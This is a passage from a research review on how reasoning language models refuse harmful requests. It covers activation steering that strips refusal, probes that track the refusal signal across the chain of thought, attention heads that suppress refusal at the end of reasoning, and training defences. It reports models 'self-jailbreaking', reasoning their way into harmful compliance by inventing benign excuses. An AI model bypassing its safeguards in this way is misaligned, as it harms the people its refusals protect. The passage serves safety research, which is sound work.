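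To keep the original reasoning, they gave the steered model the chain it had written without steering and had it write only the answer. To remove the reasoning, they made the steered model answer straight after the request. To regenerate it, they steered the model while it wrote a new chain and an answer. Finally, they gave the new chain to the unsteered model and had it write the answer.

| Chain of thought | Source of the steering direction | Compliance |
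|---|---|---|
| Original | No steering | 0% |
| Original | End of the instruction | 39% |
| Original | End of the reasoning | 43% |
| Removed | End of the instruction | 70% |
| Regenerated under steering | End of the instruction | 94% |
| Regenerated under steering | No steering | 48% |

### The case for two carriers of refusal

Four of these conditions show what changing the text and steering the activations do separately and together.

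| | Original chain | Chain written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answer written without steering | 0% | 48% |
| Answer written with steering | 39% | 94% |

Changing only the text made the model comply with 48 requests, and steering with the original text made it comply with 39. Even if these were all different requests, they would total only 87. So at least seven of the 94 requests needed both changes, assuming the conditions used the same layer and the scoring was correct.

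Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both the activations and the written reasoning. They argue that the original chain of thought reinforces refusal, because steering achieved 39% compliance with the chain in place and 70% without it. The chain written under steering produces some of the compliance even without steering, and the rest depends on steering the activations. They infer that reasoning models resist activation-level interventions better than chat models do, but that the chain of thought gives attackers another target.

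The results are good evidence that both the reasoning text and the steering affect the answer. They don't show that refusal needs more than one direction, because the text can influence the answer only through the activations that the model computes from it. A refusing chain might act through directions that the steering leaves alone, or it might produce more of the refusal direction than the steering subtracts. With the invented refusal threshold of 2.5 used earlier, a chain that raised the projection to 6 would still cause a refusal after a subtraction of 3, because the remaining projection of 3 would be above the threshold.

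Directional ablation could distinguish these possibilities, since it removes the whole component however large it is. If the model still refused most requests with the direction ablated and the original chain in place, the chain's text would have to affect refusal through other directions. Yang and colleagues did not run this test or report how large a multiple of the direction they subtracted.

### Where the low compliance rates come from

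In ordinary use, a steered model writes its own reasoning, and compliance in that condition was 94%. Arditi and colleagues got unsafe answers from Llama-3 8B about 85% of the time on the same benchmark. They used ablation instead of subtraction and an earlier version of the safety classifier, so the two rates don't show which model is easier to change, but they also don't suggest that the reasoning model resists more. Yang and colleagues write that 94% matches what steering typically achieves in chat models.

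In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, the distilled Llama model looked more resistant to ablation of the prompt direction. But that study used harder prompts, a stricter score and a different contrast, so the disagreement can't be attributed to any one of these choices.

The rates of 39% and 43% measure how often steering overrides a chain of thought that the model wrote without steering. In the paper's example of an ordinary refusal, the chain ends with a plan to decline politely, and the model then does so. A comparable test for a chat model would be to make it begin its answer with a refusal and then steer the rest. Chat models would probably look harder to steer in that test too.

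But some of the original chains are not firm arguments for refusal. In both printed examples where steering succeeded with the original chain in place, that chain contains some misgivings but works through the harmful request at length. If such cases are common among the successes, 39% overstates how often steering can overcome a firm written refusal. Sorting the 100 chains by whether they contain a plan to refuse would show whether it does.

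The 48% rate has a similar problem, because the unsteered model had to continue from a chain it would have been unlikely to write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that inserting text a model had not generated itself had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks. They recommend resampling, in which the model writes many continuations and researchers select one with the desired property. If their finding applies to refusal, the 48% rate may understate the chain's effect.

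Resampling would also work. For each request, researchers could draw many chains from the unsteered model, keep some that lead to refusal and some that lead to compliance, and steer the model after each kind. The fixed-chain test in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* is the unsteered half of this experiment. It supports the claim that the reasoning text affects refusal, and it doesn't rely on a transplanted chain.

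Some evidence also suggests that a model can detect whether a chain of thought fits its prompt. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports separate directions in GPT-OSS-120B for harmfulness, refusal and the match between prompt and reasoning. Steering along the match direction changed how much the model relied on its own reasoning. If the distilled Llama model has a similar direction, it might give a transplanted chain less weight than one of its own. The GPT-OSS-120B result also extends the search for refusal directions beyond 100 billion parameters, although steering along the refusal direction controlled the model poorly and made it deliberate endlessly.

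### What removing the reasoning does by itself

Yang and colleagues removed the reasoning chain only while steering, so the 70% rate has no unsteered baseline. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest substitute in *SafeChain*, where they varied the same model's reasoning without steering it. They used the 310 harmful requests published with StrongREJECT and 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection designed to get past safety training. The table gives the percentage of outputs that Llama Guard classified as safe.

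| Chain of thought | StrongREJECT requests | WildJailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| Empty | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| One short fixed sentence | 98.1% | 70.8% |
| Forced to continue | 61.3% | 52.0% |

Without steering, removing the chain made this model much safer. This result and the claim that the model's reasoning reinforces refusal can both be true, because the two studies used different kinds of requests. Yang and colleagues tested only requests that the model refused after reasoning, while the requests in *SafeChain* include many that it answers after reasoning. The model's reasoning can therefore support refusal on the first set of requests and undermine it on the second.

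If the unsteered model also refused nearly all of the 100 JailbreakBench requests when it had no chain, steering would account for the whole rise from about 0% to 70%. The comparison between 39% and 70% would still indicate that the original text makes steering less effective. But this distilled model mostly learned to produce answers with reasoning, so an empty chain is not a neutral baseline, and its unfamiliarity could account for some of the difference.

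Removing the written reasoning has a much smaller effect in some other reasoning models. Ri and colleagues drew 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. For 70% to 97% of prompts, the majority outcome (refusal or compliance) was the same in both settings. Where it changed, thinking tended to make the first three models comply more and GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. The distilled Llama model may therefore depend more on its written reasoning than these models, although Ri and colleagues included harmless prompts and did not steer the models.

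### The choice of layer and the scoring

The researchers tried steering at different layers, and the compliance rates with the original chain are the highest that any layer reached. They plotted results by layer for the same 100 test requests and described no separate validation set, so they appear to have used the test prompts to choose the best layer, something Arditi and colleagues avoided.

Picking the highest of many noisy results tends to overestimate the true value. If the true compliance rate were 35% at each of the model's 32 layers, the best layer would score about 45% on average with 100 requests and independent errors. The real bias is probably smaller, because the layers are tested on the same requests and so their errors are related. This bias could easily explain the difference between 39% and 43%, but not the rise from 39% to 94%. The best layer may also differ between conditions,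 so some comparisons may change both the layer and the treatment of the reasoning.

The training and test requests may also overlap. According to *JailbreakBench* (2024), 45 of its 100 harmful requests come from AdvBench, the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge and HarmBench. Yang and colleagues drew training requests from the same three sources and do not mention checking for duplicates. A few duplicates would change an average over 100 requests only slightly.

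The researchers compared two automatic scoring methods with human labels on 50 answers, apparently 25 refusals and 25 compliant answers. A search for stock phrases recognised only nine of the refusals, so it works badly for a model that words its refusals freely. A Llama Guard classifier, which the researchers used for the main results, recognised 21 refusals and 22 compliant answers.

At that error rate, the classifier would mislabel about 16 of 100 refusals as compliance, yet the baseline is exactly 0%. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, so the researchers could not have reached 0% by discarding the ones the model answered. The same model gave safe answers to fewer than half of the StrongREJECT requests. The requests or the scoring may differ enough to explain the gap between the two results, but the paper doesn't discuss it. If the unsteered model actually complied with some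 JailbreakBench requests, steering did less than the table suggests.

When the model is steered with the direction from the end of the reasoning, the printed example of compliance lists some methods and then recommends ethical alternatives. Human judges might disagree whether this counts as compliance. Such cases matter most for the 39%, 43% and 48% rates, which are close together and have margins of error of about 10 points.

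### Defence and later experiments

Yang and colleagues suggest a defence that detects a refusal signal in the activations and then suppresses the chain of thought. Their results give it limited support. Suppression would lower compliance from 94% to 70% when a steered model writes its own reasoning, but could raise it from 39% to 70% when the original chain would have led to refusal. Anyone who can steer a model's activations could probably disable the defence too.

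The *SafeChain* results make a better case for suppressing reasoning against text-only attacks, since an empty chain raised the share of safe outputs on WildJailbreak prompts from 48.8% to 96.8%. But the model then can't reason about those requests, so a detector that triggered on harmless requests would make ordinary answers worse. Yang and colleagues tested neither a detector nor harmless requests.

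Timing could matter for defenders who add the refusal direction instead of subtracting it. If addition works like subtraction in reverse, adding the direction from the start could lead the model to write reasoning that supports refusal, while adding it only when the answer begins would have to overcome the reasoning already written. The experiment did not test this, because it only steered the model away from refusal. A test would also need to measure how often the model refused harmless requests.

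The same kind of intervention on the same 100 requests gave a compliance rate of 39%, 70% or 94%, depending only on how the reasoning was handled (and perhaps on the layer). Researchers who steer a reasoning model should therefore report whether they kept, removed or regenerated the reasoning, and at which tokens they intervened. Without this information, a weak result could mean either that the direction has little control over refusal or that earlier text outweighed it.

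These rates come from one distilled model, and greedy decoding shows only its most probable chain and answer for each request. Sampling several chains would show whether steering makes a compliant chain nearly certain or only slightly more likely than a refusing one. Repeating the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B would be especially useful because OpenAI explicitly trained its reasoning for safety.

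## How the refusal signal changes during a long chain of thought

A reasoning model that answers a harmful request may never have represented the request as harmful. It may have recognised the harm and then reasoned its way to a harmless interpretation. Or it may have kept a refusal signal through most of the chain of thought and lost it just before the answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers measure activations at many points between the first and last reasoning token, because keeping, removing or regenerating the whole chain doesn't show what happens inside it.

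### Reading a signal at each position

The usual tool is a linear probe. It learns a direction w and a constant b from activations whose outcomes the researchers already know, and then estimates the probability of refusal for any activation x:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

If b is −2.5, an activation with w·x = 4 gets a probability of 0.82, and one with w·x = 2 gets 0.38. Applying the probe at successive tokens gives a curve of the probability along the chain of thought.

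If a probe predicts refusals accurately, the activations contain information about the outcome, but the model may not use that information. For example, if a model refuses most requests about weapons and answers most about fraud, a probe that detects only the topic of weapons will predict refusals well, yet removing its direction might not change them. A direction that separates refusals from answers at the last reasoning token could also encode something else in the middle of the chain. To show that a signal causes refusal, researchers have to change it, or the text that produced it, and check whether the answer changes.

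### Predicting the answer before the reasoning ends

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested how early in the chain of thought a probe can predict whether the final answer will be safe. They used two DeepSeek distilled models and three s1.1 models, which are Qwen2.5 chat models trained further on 1,000 science and maths reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1. They cut each chain after every sentence, had the model answer from there, and labelled the answer safe or unsafe. The probe's input was the last layer's activation at the end of each sentence.

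The table compares the probe with the best of several methods that use only the chain's text, tested on StrongREJECT requests with 500-token chains. F1 treats safe answers as the class to detect. PR-AUC summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs instead of one.

| Model | F1, guessing | F1, best text method | F1, probe | PR-AUC, best text method | PR-AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 27.0 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
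| s1.1-14B | 14.0 | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 44.8 | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.7 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.9 | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

The guessing score equals the share of safe answers, which differs between models, so the probe's F1 can't show whether the signal gets clearer with model size. The 14B model gave the fewest safe answers, which makes them harder to detect. The probe's advantage is convincing in s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B. In the two DeepSeek models, the probe leads on F1 but not on PR-AUC, so their activations may add little to what a reader could learn from the text.

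In s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 for predicting the final answer rose roughly linearly, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end of the chain. Chan and colleagues found the same line for chains of 500 and 4,000 tokens when they plotted F1 against the proportion of the chain that the probe had seen. Probes trained on complete chains also predicted the outcome from partial chains better than probes trained specifically to look ahead. Chan and colleagues infer that early reasoning may largely determine the outcome.

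*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), which applied probes throughout the chains of thought of seven models, likewise found that predictions about harmfulness stopped improving after roughly 1,000 tokens, while predictions about mathematics were still improving at 4,000. This plateau fits an early decision better than the steady rise in s1.1-7B does, though the two studies used different models and measures.

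The score of 50 before any reasoning may partly reflect the prompt's topic, since Chan and colleagues tested on new prompts that could still be about familiar topics. They acknowledge that the activations may correlate with the answers without causing them, and suggest testing whether the directions control refusal. A stricter test of prediction would use only prompts for which different chains lead to opposite outcomes, like those in the sentence-by-sentence resampling of the distilled Llama model, so that the topic couldn't help the probe.

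### Models that reason their way out of refusing

Training a model to reason about mathematics or code can weaken its refusals even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, examined nine such models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests, and the reasoning versions to between 60% and 95%. The judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained even one non-trivial detail, so a stricter score would give lower rates.

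In many chains, the model noted that a request was harmful but then found a reason to help anyway, such as assuming that the user was a researcher or that the question was hypothetical. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the user had not suggested the excuse. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it does not explain all of them.

When asked directly, the models still labeled 95–99% of the StrongREJECT prompts as unsafe. All of those prompts are harmful, however, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The chains of thought are better evidence that the models recognized harmful requests, since more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking chains correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

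To see what changed inside s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach extracted a compliance direction and a perceived-harmfulness direction from the Qwen2.5 model it was built on. They gave the model pairs of opposite instructions, such as to always help or always decline, and averaged its activations over the resulting answers. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, close to what Zhao and colleagues found for the refusal and harmfulness directions in Llama-2 7B.

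They then manually identified 102 cases of self-jailbreaking and measured both projections before and after the sentence containing the excuse. For comparison, they had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, and left the earlier reasoning unchanged.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
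| Rewritten without one | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

The excuse itself therefore moves both signals, and all six kinds of excuse that Yong and Bach distinguished had this effect. Speculation about legal exceptions lowered perceived harmfulness least (−1.9), and assumptions of benign intent lowered it most (−4.1). This is good evidence that the written reasoning changes how the model represents the request, but weaker evidence about the answer, because the comparison measures projections and not how often the rewritten chains ended in refusal.

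A steering experiment tests the cause of the compliance more directly. Adding the perceived-harmfulness direction after the excuse made the model refuse more often, and stronger steering had more effect. Subtracting the compliance direction also increased refusals. But Zhao and colleagues showed that adding a harmfulness direction can make a chat model refuse harmless requests too, so the recovered refusals don't prove that a fall in perceived harm caused the original compliance.

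Some of the change seems to come before the first word of reasoning. At the last token of the prompt, s1.1-7B already projected strongly towards compliance on harmful requests, whereas the original Qwen2.5 model projected strongly towards refusal. Yong and Bach take this as a sign that reasoning training makes the model more compliant in general. But the signal may partly or entirely reflect that the model is about to start reasoning. *First Token Matters* (2026) converted intermediate activations into next-word predictions and found that late layers favoured openings such as "Okay" over "Sorry", whether or not the model eventually refused.

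Perceived harmfulness at the same token was even harder to interpret, because it was negative when Yong and Bach extracted the direction from answer tokens and strongly positive when they used prompt tokens. The drop after an excuse appeared with both versions, so the changes within a chain are more reliable than the starting level.

Yong and Bach largely undid the damage by retraining s1.1-7B with 50 added examples of reasoning about safety policies. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still followed a chain of thought that contained an excuse, so an excuse alone is not enough to produce a harmful answer. The retrained model may have refused anyway because of its lower projection onto the compliance direction.

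### A drop just before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, place the failure at the end of the chain of thought. They trained a probe on last-layer activations at the final token of the template that closes the reasoning, using 256 examples of refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt.

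In poorly aligned reasoning models, including DeepSeek's distilled ones, the refusal score rose gradually, levelled off at about the same height as in better-aligned models, and then fell sharply at the closing template tokens. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which refused more reliably, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and made the models refuse more often.

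Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe's training data mix harmfulness with refusal, as the 2024 contrast did. The probe might therefore detect harm in the middle of a chain and reliably detect refusal only at the closing tokens, where the researchers trained it. The apparent loss of a refusal signal would then be a change in what the probe measures. Training a probe only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would help separate harmfulness from refusal.

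*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately in six models, and its results favour this second reading. The harmfulness signal weakened in the middle of the reasoning but remained detectable throughout, and it recovered at the start of the answer. Each layer's small per-token network contributed only weakly to refusal a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chain. This contribution then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the first position of the answer, compared with 13.94 when the model answered without reasoning. These results suggest that the models represent harmfulness throughout the reasoning but produce most of the refusal signal only when they start to answer.

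Ri and colleagues report a third shape, which they call a refusal valley. In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, their measure was high at the first generated position, dropped through the body of the chain and recovered as the reasoning ended. Yin and colleagues also found that the signal in Phi and Qwen3 models doesn't collapse at the end, but they found a plateau in the middle rather than a low point. The two studies measured the activations differently, so the shape of a curve alone can't establish where in the chain refusal is determined.

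The strongest evidence from Yin and colleagues comes from an intervention on attention heads, the parts of each layer's attention mechanism that copy different information from earlier tokens. The researchers fed each head's output at the closing tokens to the probe by itself and found a few heads that lowered the refusal score. Silencing 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. Without the intervention, the rates for the two smaller DeepSeek models were 31–32% on JailbreakBench and 19–38% on WildJailbreak.

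Those heads therefore affect whether the models give harmful answers, but Yin and colleagues don't report the effect of silencing random heads as a control, or how often the altered models refused harmless requests. They also mention that silencing many heads can make the output collapse into meaningless text, which a safety classifier would count as safe.

They also used the size of the drop to choose training examples. Training on the 700 examples with the largest drops lowered attack success on JailbreakBench to 5.0% in the distilled Llama model and 3.0% in the distilled Qwen model. Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples lowered it to 2.5% and 1.0%. A random set of 700 might have done almost as well, because 50 safety examples were enough for s1.1-7B.

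### Comparing the three accounts

Each explanation makes its own prediction about the signals and about which intervention should restore refusal.

| Explanation | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm not recognised | Weak from the start | Weak throughout | A stronger harmfulness signal at the prompt |
| Harm reinterpreted | Falls after particular sentences | Falls with it | Replacing those sentences |
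| Refusal lost at the end | Stays high | Falls at the closing tokens | An intervention at those tokens |

Failure to recognise harm is the least likely general explanation for these English results, because the model often states the harm in its chain of thought and probes can detect it throughout. The other two explanations can both be true of the same model. An excuse in the middle of the chain could lower perceived harmfulness, and attention heads at the closing tokens could then carry information from the excuse forward and suppress refusal. A curve averaged over hundreds of chains could look flat even if each chain's own curve dipped after an excuse, because the excuses come at different points.

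Researchers could test this link in the two DeepSeek models that both teams studied. They would rewrite each excuse, as Yong and Bach did, then measure the drop in the refusal signal at the closing tokens and how often the model refused. If the drop disappeared and the model refused, the earlier reasoning would have caused the drop. If the drop remained, the model would have a separate problem in the transition from reasoning to answering.

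It is also unclear how far a single direction could repair either failure, because *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reports strong control over refusal through one direction in Qwen3-14B but less complete results from ablation in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

### Making the decision before reasoning

If reasoning erodes refusal, a model might be safer if it decided whether to refuse before it started reasoning. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained six models to do this with a method called PreSafe. They first recorded which requests a safer model refused (for example, the same model with its reasoning switched off), then trained a small text classifier to predict those refusals.

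Next, they attached a linear probe to the reasoning model. The probe's input was the last-layer activation averaged over the request, before any reasoning. They trained the probe and the model together so that the probe's output matched the classifier's, which taught the model to represent the decision in its activations at the prompt. At the same time, they trained the model on examples to answer harmless requests with a chain of thought and refuse harmful ones immediately. They discarded the probe after training.

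The table gives refusal rates for the 313 harmful StrongREJECT requests and 500 everyday instructions from Alpaca.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.0% | 94.6% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.1% | 92.9% | 4.4% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 49.4% | 95.2% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 97.1% | 16.8% | 10.4% |
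| Qwen3-8B | 73.6% | 95.5% | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 33.0% | 93.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |

Refusal of harmful requests rose above 92% in every model. Refusal of harmless ones rose clearly in two models, fell clearly in Qwen3-4B and changed little in the others. Before training, refusal rates on these everyday instructions were surprisingly high, so the automatic judge may have counted some unhelpful or unfinished answers as refusals. The two smaller DeepSeek models did about as well on mathematics and science benchmarks as before training.

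An ablation on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B separates the probe's effect from the effect of the training examples. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

| Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Examples only | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Examples and probe | 5.4% | 18.8% |

Most of the improvement on plain requests comes from the examples, while most of the improvement on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise their purpose, comes from the probe. Strengthening the safety signal at the prompt therefore seems to help where examples of immediate refusal don't generalise well.

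The experiment doesn't show whether the timing of the decision matters. Chen and colleagues trained the models to refuse harmful requests without reasoning, so a correctly refused request never had a chain of thought that could produce an excuse. A fairer test would train a second copy with the same requests and probe, but have it reason before refusing.

Results for the retrained s1.1-7B suggest that such a copy might do well. That model reasons before it refuses, and its attack success rates were 4.9% on StrongREJECT and 19.7% on WildJailbreak, close to PreSafe's 5.4% and 18.8%. The models, judges and test prompts differ, so the match could be a coincidence, but a model can evidently reach low rates without deciding before it reasons. An early decision can also be the wrong one, since the distilled Llama model often settles the outcome in its first sentence and still answers many harmful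 requests.

### Reasoning in other languages

Three searches of research preprints found no experiment that extracted, ablated or added a refusal direction in a reasoning model that was prompted in, or reasoned in, a language other than English. The searches didn't cover news or the wider web, so such an experiment may exist. Yong and Bach say they didn't explore generalisation across languages.

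The closest work is *ACTR* (2026), a training method for multilingual safety. It traces a safety gap between languages to particular neurons at the transition from reasoning to answer, and notes that a model may reason about safety and then give an inconsistent answer. This resembles the late loss of refusal that Yin and colleagues describe, but in several languages. Other evidence concerns only models' behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites tests by Romero-Arjona and colleagues that found safety weaknesses in Spanish and Basque.

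Results from chat models can't fill this gap, because a reasoning model may receive a request in Thai and reason about it in English. Ablating an English direction could then remove refusal just because the reasoning was in English. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same harmful requests in English and Thai, having it reason in each language, and ablating the English direction in all four combinations of request and reasoning language. If refusal disappeared only when the model reasoned in English, the direction would depend on the language of the chain, whereas disappearance in all four cases would show that it transfers between languages in reasoning models much as it does in chat models. They would also need to ablate random directions and check that the model can reason competently in Thai, since incoherent reasoning could change the refusal rate by itself.
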